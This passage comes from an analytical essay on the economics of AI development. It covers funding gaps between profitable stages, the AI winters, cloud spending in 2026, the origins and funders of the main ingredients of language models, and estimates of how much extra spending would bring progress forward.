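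The condition is hard to meet because it fails if even one stage earns too little to fund the next. If each stage independently had a 90% chance of earning enough, the chance that every stage would do so is 53% for a path of six stages and 12% for a path of 20.

Suppose a firm needs six stages to get from today's software to a human-level machine, and five of them are profitable.

| Stage | Cost | Sales | Profit | Total profit so far |
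|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 35 |
| 4 | 80 | 10 | −70 | −35 |
| 5 | 160 | 240 | 80 | 45 |
| 6 | 320 | 600 | 280 | 325 |

The whole path earns $325 million, but a firm that judges each stage by its own sales will stop after stage 3. Its savings of $35 million would not cover the cost of stage 4 anyway, and a bank will not lend against sales of $10 million.

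A public agency could cover the gap with a $70 million grant. It might have its own use for a program that few customers want, as the American military did for Moravec's robot maps, so it would not need any interest in human-level machines. A rich patron could also pay, out of curiosity or a wish to see the final machine.

Investors would want a share of the later profits. Stages 5 and 6 together earn $360 million, so an investor should put up the $70 million if the chance of reaching both is better than 19%. An investor who considers only stage 5, which earns $80 million, would have to be 88% sure of success. Paying for the gap is much easier to justify with the final goal in mind, and this is the best argument for deliberate investment in this example.

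Even an investor with the final goal in mind may refuse to fund a step. If the $360 million in profits arrives ten years later and investors demand a return of 15% a year, it is worth only $89 million today, and the investment is worth making only if the chance of success is above 79%. If rivals also copy the work and take half of the later profits, the investment loses money even when success is certain.

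### How much of the value innovators keep

Rivals usually copy a new product, and customers usually pay less for it than it is worth to them. According to ITIF, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture only about 2.2% of the total benefit to society from their innovations. At that rate, an improvement worth $10 billion to society would earn its developer $220 million. If it cost $300 million to develop, no firm would fund it for profit, even though it would be worth about 33 times its cost to society.

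AI research has many improvements of this kind. Anyone can use Muon, the training method from the speedrun, without paying the person who introduced it. The benefit goes to the developers who use it to train models more cheaply, and to their customers.

Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average across the American economy, and a firm that keeps its methods secret or has few competitors can capture much more. Even a small share can be enough if the total is very large. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the pay of all the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year, and 2.2% of that would be $1.1 trillion. Capturing only a small share is therefore least of a problem at the last stage, because a machine that can do anyone's job is valuable enough to reward its maker many times over. It is a bigger problem at the intermediate stages, when the product is still mediocre and the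 most valuable result may be an idea that everyone can use.

### The AI winters

Funding for AI has collapsed before, in periods researchers call AI winters. The encyclopedia article *AI winter* dates the two main ones to 1974–80 and 1987–93, and lists several smaller episodes. In 1966, American agencies lost interest in machine translation after spending about $20 million on it. A review had found that the programs were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. Translation software is now a standard example of a profitable AI product, but for decades it did not earn enough to fund its own development.

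Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests for AI funding, and asked James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, to assess the field. Lighthill (1973), in *Artificial Intelligence*, approved of practical automation and of computer models of the nervous system, but saw little merit in the work on general-purpose robots that was supposed to connect the two. His main technical complaint was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search as its problems get larger. McCarthy, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, noted that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field, and protested that AI researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning.

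Lighthill's test was whether each kind of research served a practical or scientific purpose of its own, and the research meant to bridge the two had no users on either side. He may have been right about the programs of his day, but an intermediate stage on the way to general intelligence will often fail that test.

*AI winter* (2021), a later version of the encyclopedia article, describes the result as the complete dismantling of AI research in England. That is an exaggeration, because the article also lists Essex and Sussex, along with Edinburgh in Scotland, as universities where the work continued. Large sums returned in 1983, when the British government responded to Japan's Fifth Generation project by launching the Alvey programme, with £350 million for computing research, including AI. Rivalry brought the money back, as Bales and colleagues would expect, but it took ten years.

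American AI researchers depended heavily on one customer, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, which supplied most of the country's money for AI from the 1960s to the 1990s. IBM had helped launch the field in the 1950s, but around 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for AI, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In the early 1970s DARPA began to ask for military results. It wanted a program that could take spoken commands from pilots, and in 1974 it cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract with Carnegie Mellon University, whose system understood only sentences with a rigid word order.

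Professors had few other sources of funding, since the federal government supplied the vast majority of university funds for computing research, as the National Research Council also found. Speech recognition survived partly because IBM and Bell Laboratories kept working on it. Even so, customers could not buy software that took dictation at a normal speaking pace until the late 1990s. An essay in praise of federal research, also called *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that industry plans over too short a period to have justified the work that AI's later successes depended on. IBM's retreat around 1960 supports this, though its long work on speech recognition shows that a large company can sometimes wait a long time for results.

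The second winter is a better test of the commercial argument, because by the 1980s companies were paying for AI themselves. They bought expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of them, XCON, chose the components for orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and saved the company an estimated $40 million over six years. Many expert systems ran on machines built for the programming language Lisp, and these machines became a business worth about half a billion dollars.

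The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could do the same work for much less. Expert systems were also expensive to update and made absurd mistakes in cases their rules did not cover. XCON had paid for itself, but its success did not fund more general systems. A firm that wanted an expert system for a new subject had to interview new specialists and write new rules, so each sale did little to make the next system cheaper or more capable.

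Some of the money moved to neural networks. *Military Funding* reports that in 1988 DARPA proposed an eight-year, $390 million programme on them, with seven military uses in mind, all complex sonar, radar or infrared systems. Janet Lupo, who directed the office responsible, announced that "The future of machine intelligence is not AI", presumably meaning by AI programs made of hand-written rules. Most researchers had abandoned neural networks around 1970, long before anyone could make money from them. Today's language models are neural networks, so the search for quick results had steered people away, for more than a decade, from the method that eventually worked.

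Both AI winters ended, which supports a weak version of the incentive argument. Interest in AI returned within about ten years, and a core of researchers kept working in the meantime. But governments were responsible for much of the recovery, so the winters give little support to the stronger claim that each step's sales will pay for the next.

### Spending and sales in 2026

Companies now spend far more on AI than any government programme did. The table shows the figures, in billions of dollars, that the four largest buyers of computing equipment gave investors in January and February 2026.

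| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Annual sales of cloud computing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 200 | 129 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 175–185 | 59 |
| Microsoft | 150, at the rate of late 2025 | over 75 |
| Meta | 115–135 | – |

The total is about $655 billion, two and a half times the cloud sales. Much of the money comes from older businesses such as advertising, office software and online shopping. These companies can therefore get through an unprofitable stage without a grant, which the firms that sold Lisp machines could not do.

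We can roughly estimate how much of the spending current AI sales justify. Suppose three-quarters of the total, or about $490 billion, goes to AI. If the equipment lasts five years, it costs $98 billion a year. If electricity, staff and everything else cost as much again, AI has to bring in about $196 billion a year to break even. When the four companies announced these plans, OpenAI's sales were running at a little over $20 billion a year and Anthropic's at $14 billion, together 17% of the amount needed. If other firms' sales brought AI sales to $60 billion, that would be 31%.

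The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Google and Meta also use AI to choose which advertisements to show, which brings in money that nobody records as AI sales. But the recorded AI sales also have to pay for chips that companies bought in earlier years.

Firms have to justify the remaining 70 or 80% of spending by what they expect to earn later, but those earnings need not come from human-level machines. To close the gap, sales of $34 billion would have to grow about sixfold. Anthropic's annual rate of sales rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026, so firms could plausibly get there by selling better programming assistants. The share of spending that makes sense only if general AI arrives could be anything from zero to about four-fifths. Company accounts cannot narrow this range, because the same chips serve both current products and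 the pursuit of general AI.

Hopes for general AI probably matter more to the developers than to the cloud companies, which can rent their chips to other customers. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025. In February 2026 it told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, or roughly $120 billion a year, which is about nine times its 2025 revenue. Nobody would lend a company that much relative to its sales, year after year, for small improvements to a product such as translation.

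### How much a planner would spend

Epoch AI built an economic model called GATE to study how investment in AI and economic growth affect each other. It works as follows:

1. Investment buys chips and data centres, and pays for research that makes both hardware and software more efficient.
2. With more computing power for training and running models, AI can do a larger share of the tasks that people do at work.
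3. The economy produces more, and some of the extra output goes back into AI.

In the model, a social planner chooses how much to invest at each point to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. With the default settings, Potlogea and Ho found that the best investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output that year. The four companies' plans for 2026 come to about half of one percent of world output.

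The planner spends this much to bring forward the automation of all work, which would be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement of the model, explains that the investment comes well before AI produces much of value. In the six-stage example, the planner pays for stage 4 because all the profits from stage 6 go to the same society that bears the cost.

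Potlogea and Ho tried two changes to make the model behave more like real investors. First, they had the planner ignore much of the benefit that research brings to others, as a firm would, but this barely changed the initial investment. They then added uncertainty, with a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together, the two changes cut the initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far above actual spending.

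Ignoring the benefits to others made little difference in the model, so it gives little support to the explanation Nordhaus's figure suggests, that companies spend too little because they capture too little of the value they create. Potlogea and Ho say they are not sure what explains the gap. They mention fear of regulation or special taxes, the unknown cost of robots, and the possibility that investors can see mistakes in the model. The last possibility deserves considerable weight because, with its default settings, the model also predicted that the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely.

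GATE is also a poor test of whether AI can fund its own development. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), uses a planner in place of competing firms, so the model has no prices and no rivals who copy one another. The model also assumes that any task can be automated with enough computing power and research, which rules out a stage where money runs out because nobody knows what to try next. It does show that the potential gains are large enough to justify much more spending than today's, even for someone who sees a 50% chance that AI will stall before automating a third of all tasks.

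### Falling shares and local votes

A large potential reward does not guarantee steady funding, and AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026. Lower share prices matter most to developers that cover their costs by selling shares. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion by selling about 8% of the company. At a valuation a quarter lower, it would have had to sell 10.5% to raise the same amount. That would be unpleasant but affordable, and a developer is in real trouble only if investors stop buying its shares altogether.

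Local votes against data centres in November 2026 point to another way funding can falter. A town that votes to keep a data centre out comes close to active prevention in Chalmers's sense, whatever its reasons. Such votes are also local in Bales and colleagues' sense, since a company can build in the next county or another country. But moving takes time and money, and a developer that has already ordered its chips loses sales every month the chips sit without power. If most places with enough electricity refused, some projects that are profitable today would no longer be worth building.

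## Who paid for the ingredients of today's AI, and why

Incentives can only suggest who would pay for the next steps towards a human-level machine, but we can look up who paid for the earlier ones, because researchers usually thank their funders in their papers and companies announce what they hope to build. The table lists the main ingredients of current language models by date.

| Ingredient | Who paid | What they wanted | Was human-level AI a stated aim? |
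|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (1986) | The US Navy and a private foundation | An account of how networks can learn | No |
| Text on the web (from 1991) | Everyone who put up a web page | Readers and customers | No |
| Graphics chips (from 1999) | People who play video games | Faster, more realistic pictures | No |
| ImageNet (2009) | American science grants, universities, technology companies | Programs that recognise objects | No |
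| AlexNet (2012) | A Canadian university and research funds | Better image recognition | No |
| Transformer (2017) | Google | Better and cheaper translation | No |
| Training on human feedback (2017) | OpenAI and DeepMind | A way to give AI goals that are hard to write down | Yes |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 (2019–20) | OpenAI's donors and Microsoft | One model for many language tasks | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning (2024–25) | OpenAI's investors and a Chinese hedge fund | Models that can solve harder problems | Yes |

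### From a Navy grant to two gaming cards

Backpropagation trains a neural network by comparing its answer with the right one, working backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusting every connection slightly. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous with a short paper in *Nature* in 1986. One of their networks learned 100 facts about who was related to whom in two families, then correctly inferred the four they had held back. The Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation funded the work. The researchers were interested in how a network could form useful internal descriptions of the world, and they noted that brains probably don't learn this way.

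The text came from people who did not know they were helping. Tim Berners-Lee designed the web at CERN, the European physics laboratory, so that scientists could share documents. About 60% of the text used to train GPT-3 came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages run by a charity. For GPT-2, OpenAI had used pages linked from the discussion site Reddit and kept only links that other users had rated well, so Reddit users had sorted the training text without pay.

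ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues built it because they thought object-recognition programs needed far more examples, and they paid people through Amazon's online job market to check the labels. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, trained a network, now called AlexNet, on 1.2 million of these photographs. The training took five or six days on two gaming graphics cards that cost about $500 each. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses did not include the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

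Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote that they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Gamers were already paying for the faster chips, so the researchers did not have to persuade anyone to do so. Moravec had described something similar across the chip industry. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers warned that circuits could not shrink much further. Research laboratories had developed solutions years earlier, and manufacturers spent enormous sums turning these into products when they needed them. AI researchers benefited from this progress without paying for it. That changed in about 2017, when Nvidia began adding circuits specifically for neural networks to its data-centre chips.

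### A cheaper way to translate

Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. The best translation programs of the time mostly read a sentence one word after another. A transformer compares all the words with each other at once, which suits graphics chips because they can do many calculations at the same time.

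On a standard test of English-to-French translation, the transformer scored 41.8 after about 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP of training. Google's earlier system, which combined several models, scored 41.2 after 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, almost 50 times as much. A firm that cared only about translation could have used the new design just to reduce its training compute. OpenAI used it to train GPT-3 with 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, nearly 300 times as much as the older Google system and more than 13,000 times as much as the original transformer.

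Google also used transformers in its own products, and by 2019 one was helping its search engine interpret queries. Google had therefore recovered the cost of developing them without anyone training a model like GPT-3.

### Money for general intelligence

DeepMind's founders described their plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Private investors backed them from 2010, years before the company had anything to sell. In 2015, DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on a program that played 1980s Atari games, which few buyers would have paid for. The researchers wrote that they had wanted one algorithm that could learn many different tasks, "a central goal of general artificial intelligence".

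OpenAI's first statement was more cautious, closer to preparing for human-level AI than to promising to build it. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its founders expected people to keep removing the limits of narrow systems until, in the extreme case, the systems matched humans on virtually every intellectual task. They could not say when that would happen, but by then they wanted there to be a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Backers including Amazon's cloud business and the Indian company Infosys committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

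Within about a year the plan had become much more expensive. According to OpenAI, its leaders began estimating in early 2017 how much computing AGI might take, and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) quotes Musk, one of OpenAI's backers, as writing, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." While OpenAI was a non-profit, Musk gave it under $45 million and other donors gave over $90 million, in total roughly a seventh of the promised billion. According to an OpenAI timeline (2024), Musk and the other leaders agreed in summer 2017 to set up a for-profit company.

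OpenAI was already looking for billions of dollars to spend on computing before June 2017, when Google published the transformer design that OpenAI would spend the money on. This is good evidence that OpenAI's budget followed from its aim rather than from the success of a particular product.

Stated aims may not reflect real motives, though. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the industry, points out that "AGI" also serves as a marketing and recruitment tool and helps keep investment coming. But if investors pay because they believe in AGI, their investment is deliberate even if the company uses the word as advertising. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 is harder to classify. The two companies said that the money would support building AGI, but the deal also made Microsoft OpenAI's only supplier of cloud computing, which gave Microsoft a reason to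 invest even if AGI never arrived.

### GPT-3 as a bet

OpenAI's researchers built up to GPT-3 in stages, training eight models that ranged from 125 million to 175 billion adjustable numbers. The seven smaller models together took about 515 days of computing at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The largest took 3,640 days, about seven-eighths of the total.

It was not obvious from the smaller models that the largest would be worth paying for. Stopping after the seventh model, the second-largest, would have saved most of the money, but that model was much worse at arithmetic. Given some worked examples, it added pairs of two-digit numbers correctly about half the time, while the largest got them all right. The largest could also add three-digit numbers about 80% of the time. It had not simply memorised the answers, since the researchers searched its training text for 2,000 of these sums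 and found only 17.

GPT-3's best-known surprise was that it could learn a task from examples in the prompt, the text a user types in. If the prompt contains a few English words with their French translations, followed by one more English word, the model can supply the French for it. Nothing inside the model changes. Nobody designed this ability, which arose from training on next-word prediction. But GPT-2 had already shown a weak form of it, and the GPT-3 researchers wrote that it might plausibly grow with the size of the model. So although the first signs were luck, the strong version came from an experiment that somebody chose to fund.

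OpenAI spent a few million dollars training GPT-3, less than 1% of what Microsoft had invested in the company the year before. Microsoft made the larger bet by funding a laboratory that would want to try such things. A product manager with the same budget but without OpenAI's conviction about scale could easily have chosen a safer project.

### Lucky finds and expensive models

Some discoveries were lucky and cheap. In 2017 OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, using four graphics chips for a month. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews. The researchers said they were very surprised, and the result encouraged them to try predicting text on a larger scale. Two other OpenAI researchers accidentally left some small networks training on arithmetic for days instead of hours. The networks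 memorised their training examples early on, and much later began to give correct answers to sums that weren't in those examples.

GPT-2's ability to translate French was a different sort of accident. OpenAI had tried to remove all non-English pages from the training text, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes. The model could still translate French into English, badly but better than some programs designed to learn translation from texts that weren't paired with translations. Anyone could have tested for this ability in an afternoon, but only after someone had trained GPT-2.

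The same is true of several later finds. In 2022 researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic questions, which cost nothing, raised the score of a model descended from GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7%. OpenAI had people rank a model's answers and trained the model to produce the kind they preferred, which took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

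Training AI with human feedback also began as safety research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a way to direct AI systems toward goals that nobody could write as a formula. They taught a simulated robot to backflip by asking a person about 900 times which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. The method later helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use, so a product benefited from money that people had spent with human-level AI in mind.

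Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model for reaching correct answers without prescribing the steps. OpenAI announced the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that is backed by a hedge fund and says it is pursuing AGI, published a fuller account of a similar method. During training, the score of its model R1-Zero on a hard mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps without being shown how. DeepSeek put the cost of this stage for the related model R1 at $294,000, about a twentieth of the cost of the underlying model's final training run.

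Stanley and Lehman would recognise these as stepping stones. But finding most of them required access to a large trained model, and by 2019 the largest came from laboratories with big budgets. Luck still played a part, but this spending gave more people a chance to find them.

### Two studies of earlier inventions

In the 1960s two American government agencies tried to work out which research had led to earlier technologies, and they reached opposite conclusions. The Defense Department, which wanted to know whether its research was worth the money, sent teams of scientists and engineers to examine 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a cargo plane. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969), each team looked for science and technology that an earlier system of the same type had lacked, then used documents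 and interviews to trace it back to the people who first had the idea. The teams found 710 such contributions and thought a longer search would have found two to three times as many.

The Defense Department had supported 95% of the knowledge used, directly or through its contractors, although it accounted for only about $10 billion of the $16 billion that Americans spent on science and technology in the period. In 61% of the events, the researchers were trying to meet the needs of a specific system. Only two of the 710 events (about 0.3%) came from undirected science, meaning research done purely to learn more.

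The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) appeared soon after the first Hindsight results, and Pitt, Michael and Bookman (2019) call it a counter-study. Its researchers traced five civilian innovations and concluded that all five originated in research with no practical mission.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers traced | 20 military systems | Magnetic ferrites, the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation |
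| Events | 710 | About 340 |
| How far back they looked | To 1945 | To the 1850s |
| Share from research without a mission | About 0.3% | About 70% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how far back the researchers looked. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events had happened more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Out of 100 typical events, about 70 were non-mission, 20 were mission-oriented and 10 were development work. A 20-year limit would keep 70 × 0.30 = 21 of the non-mission events and 20 × 0.62 ≈ 12 of the mission-oriented events. If it also kept all the development work, the non-mission share would be

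21 / (21 + 12 + 10) ≈ 49%.

The shorter window cuts the share from 70% to about half. That is still far above 0.3%, so the window explains only part of the difference.

Hindsight excluded even more old science by comparing each weapon with an earlier one and leaving out anything both relied on, such as the basic physics of a rocket. In *Project Hindsight*, the study's summary for the journal *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson report that only 10% of the innovations they counted had existed when the earlier weapon was designed. TRACES started from things that had no predecessor of the same kind. The two groups also used different categories, so one group's new technology could be the other's non-mission research.

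Both agencies had an interest in the result. The National Science Foundation funds research without a mission, and Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses it of using very unscientific studies to discredit Hindsight. But the Defense Department also concluded from Hindsight that it should keep asking for research money. The department was fairly candid in its report about the study's limits, and acknowledged that people who wanted a smaller amplifier but knew no wave mechanics would hardly have invented the transistor. A count of events gives the transistor no more weight than a minor improvement to a torpedo.

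The table of AI ingredients has the same weakness, because the result depends on the year the count starts. Four of the ingredients date from 2015 or later, and three of those came from organisations that were aiming for human-level AI. Starting in 1985 brings in all nine and lowers the share from three-quarters to a third. Going back to the calculus behind backpropagation would lower it further. Neither start year is wrong, but claims that deliberate investment produced today's AI, or that it hardly mattered, usually depend on which one was chosen.

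### Inventions that several people made

The payment for a discovery may not have mattered, because somebody else might have made the same discovery soon afterwards. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention becomes likely once its parts exist. For example, many people could try to build a steamboat once there were steam engines.

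We can't tell from the list how common this is, because it leaves out inventions that only one person made. Some of the pairs are only roughly the same invention. Still, backpropagation fits the argument very well. Seppo Linnainmaa published the central calculation in Helsinki in 1970 to track rounding errors. Paul Werbos proposed using it to train models in his 1974 Harvard thesis, which was about forecasting in the social sciences. Yann LeCun and David Parker each described versions in 1985. So AI would probably have lost very little if the Navy had refused its grant.

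A single funder matters less when more teams are working without its support. Suppose that an average of three teams would independently make a discovery within some period, and that the number follows a Poisson distribution. If a funder that supports a third of the effort withdraws, the average falls to two, and the chance that nobody makes the discovery rises from e<sup>−3</sup>, or 5%, to e<sup>−2</sup>, or 14%. If the average is instead one and the funder supports 90% of the effort, its withdrawal reduces the average to 0.1 and raises that chance from e<sup>−1</sup>, or 37%, to e<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 90%.

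Backpropagation was like the first case, since it took little more than pencil, paper and a modest computer. Training GPT-3 was closer to the second. In 2017, researchers at Baidu, a Chinese search company with products to improve, reported that errors in language, translation, image and speech tasks fall predictably as a network gets more data. OpenAI published its own curves showing this pattern more than two years later, but Baidu did not train a model of GPT-3's size before OpenAI did.

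Rivals copied later steps quickly. DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot, published their reasoning methods within days of each other in January 2025. OpenAI had already announced that reinforcement learning worked, though it kept the details secret, so the two methods are not independent inventions in Ogburn and Thomas's sense.

Hindsight's teams found another reason to want several funders. In the cases they examined where someone other than a recognised expert made an important scientific contribution, the researcher's peers had disagreed about the approach, and the researcher had moved elsewhere and found new funding. Hinton similarly left the United States for Canada in 1987, partly because he disliked military funding, and Canadian research funds supported him through years when few others believed in neural networks. No single funder was essential in his case, but having more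 than one helped.

### How far the pattern holds

Of the six ingredients that people pursuing AGI later put together, only web text and graphics chips were spillovers from outside AI. The researchers behind backpropagation, ImageNet and AlexNet were already studying how machines could learn or see, and Google paid for the transformer to improve a product. All six could still exist without deliberate investment in human-level AI. If we also removed spending on AI products, we would lose the transformer and perhaps some of the money for ImageNet.

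The second half fits better. Organisations that said they wanted human-level AI paid for human feedback, the large GPT models and reasoning, although Microsoft's commercial motives make even this fit imperfect. The work also involved more than assembling existing parts, since a project with a definite aim can use old parts and still have to pay for the missing ones. Hindsight's report describes three military projects, including the LANCE missile, that began after planners were assured that the necessary knowledge existed. It did not, and 41% of the events for LANCE took place after development had started. The designers of the Polaris A-1 missile, by contrast, had a tight schedule and used surprisingly little new technology. They adapted its shock protection partly from the gear that stops aircraft when they land.

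We can't tell whether language models would have grown as large as GPT-3 without money from people aiming for general intelligence. By February 2020, before GPT-3 came out, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had each trained a language model at least five times as large as GPT-2. All three had products to sell, so perhaps one of them would have reached GPT-3's size through incremental engineering. But they had all seen GPT-2, and Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI, so the pursuit of general intelligence may have influenced their work too.

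The table also includes only successes. It omits ambitious projects such as Cyc and Japan's Fifth Generation project, which left little that today's models use, and commercial failures such as the Lisp machines. A fair estimate of how much each kind of funding achieves would need to include both kinds of failure.

The researchers would still have been there without the money. Before Sutskever helped found OpenAI, he worked at Google, where in 2014 he and two colleagues published one of the first successful neural networks for translation. Without OpenAI, he might have stayed and argued for larger models at a company that had both the computers and a translation service to improve. He might have persuaded Google a few years later, or he might have spent those years improving its translations.

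## How much sooner money brings the result, and what happens when it slows

If Google would have trained a model like GPT-3 a few years later without OpenAI's example, then OpenAI's backers paid to get it those few years sooner. Moravec tried to estimate the cost of such a head start in March 1998, after Hanson asked whether Moravec's views implied firing most AI researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest.

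### Moravec's budget

In Moravec's model, a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. Full human performance takes 100 million MIPS, which is a million (about 2<sup>19.9</sup>) times the workstation's starting speed. A thousand researchers with a workstation each, at a total cost of $200 million a year, therefore wait about 20 years. If ten researchers share the same total computing, each has 100 (about 2<sup>6.6</sup>) times as much, so they wait 6.6 years less.

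Moravec described this as firing people and spending the money on computers, but in his figures most of the savings go unspent. He held computer spending at $100 million in every scenario while wages fell, so the group with ten researchers spends only $101 million a year in total. The last two columns below show what happens if the group spends the full $200 million.

| Researchers | Workstations' worth of computing each (Moravec) | Years to wait | Computing each with the full $200 million | Years to wait |
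|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 19.9 | 1 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 2 | 18.9 | 3 | 18.3 |
| 125 | 8 | 16.9 | 15 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 13.3 | 199 | 12.3 |

The correction makes little difference, because doubling a budget saves only one year when prices halve every year.

Moravec objected that confiscating everyone else's computers would cause a political row and cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that by Moravec's own logic it would still be worth doing, because a tenth of the money, shared among a hundredth of the researchers, would give each of them ten times the computing and save 3.3 years.

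This conclusion is absurd because the model assumes that any number of researchers, however small, will have all the necessary ideas by the time the hardware is ready. Hanson said the model needed a production function, a formula for how quickly researchers make successful trials, given their number and the power of their machines. Suppose, for example, that both count equally, so that quadrupling either one doubles the rate of discovery. Compared with the original thousand, ten researchers with $199 million of computing would then work at

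√(10/1,000 × 199/100) ≈ 0.14

of the speed, or about a seventh. Under this formula the best plan is to spend equal amounts on wages and computers, as Moravec's first group did.

Hanson also noted that if adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough. That would probably fail, because many discoveries build on earlier ones and have to be made in order, no matter how many people are hired.

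### Turning money into time

Moravec's sums follow a general rule. Suppose that only computation limits progress and that its price halves every *d* years. A budget that buys *B* units of computing today buys *B* × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> units after *t* years, so it reaches a requirement of *C* units when

*t* = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*C*/*B*).

Spending *k* times as much replaces *B* with *kB*, which brings the date forward by

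*d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*k*) years.

For a thousandfold increase, log<sub>2</sub>(*k*) is about 10, so the extra money saves ten halving times. With Moravec's *d* of one year, that would be ten years.

A more recent value of *d* comes from *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which compares the rental prices of two AI processors. In 2019 Google charged $8 an hour for a device that performed 420 trillion operations a second. In 2024 an Nvidia H100, rated at 1,979 trillion, cost $3.44 an hour. A dollar therefore bought 11 times as many operations, and *d* was 1.4 years. But the H100's rating assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications, which training runs rarely allow. Without that assumption, a dollar bought 5.5 times as many operations, and *d* was 2.0 years. A budget 1,000 times larger then saves about 20 years, the same as at Shulman and Bostrom's 2012 rate.

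Because the time saved grows with the logarithm of the budget, each year saved costs more than the last. With a *d* of two years, raising a budget from $1 million to $10 million brings the date forward by 6.6 years, and so does raising it from $10 billion to $100 billion.

Better algorithms shorten the wait as well, and so reduce what the extra money is worth.

| Yearly gain in efficiency from algorithms | What a thousandfold larger budget saves |
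|---|---|
| None | 20 years |
| 1.6 times | 8.5 years |
| 3 times | 4.8 years |

Which row applies depends on how fast algorithms would improve if nobody had the larger budget.

### Hardware, algorithms and spending

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress mostly support the bottom row. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year. Another group estimated a 3-fold yearly gain, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed 4-fold.

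The training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. If cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4, larger spending accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.9. The three sources multiply, so logarithms give each one's share of the total.

| Source | Yearly factor | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Larger spending | 2.9 | 43% |
| Better algorithms | 2.8 | 42% |
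| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 14% |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, likewise concluded that growth in compute had contributed more than better algorithms. On these figures, a little over half of the progress would continue if every budget were frozen, because hardware and algorithms would keep improving.

The breakdown leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers apply after a model has learned to predict text. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that three of four measures of ability began to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at a piece of code and no outside tools, showed no such acceleration. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was better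 at coding and search. So models can improve without larger training runs, though the experiments behind such gains also use a lot of compute.

### Algorithms that need large computers

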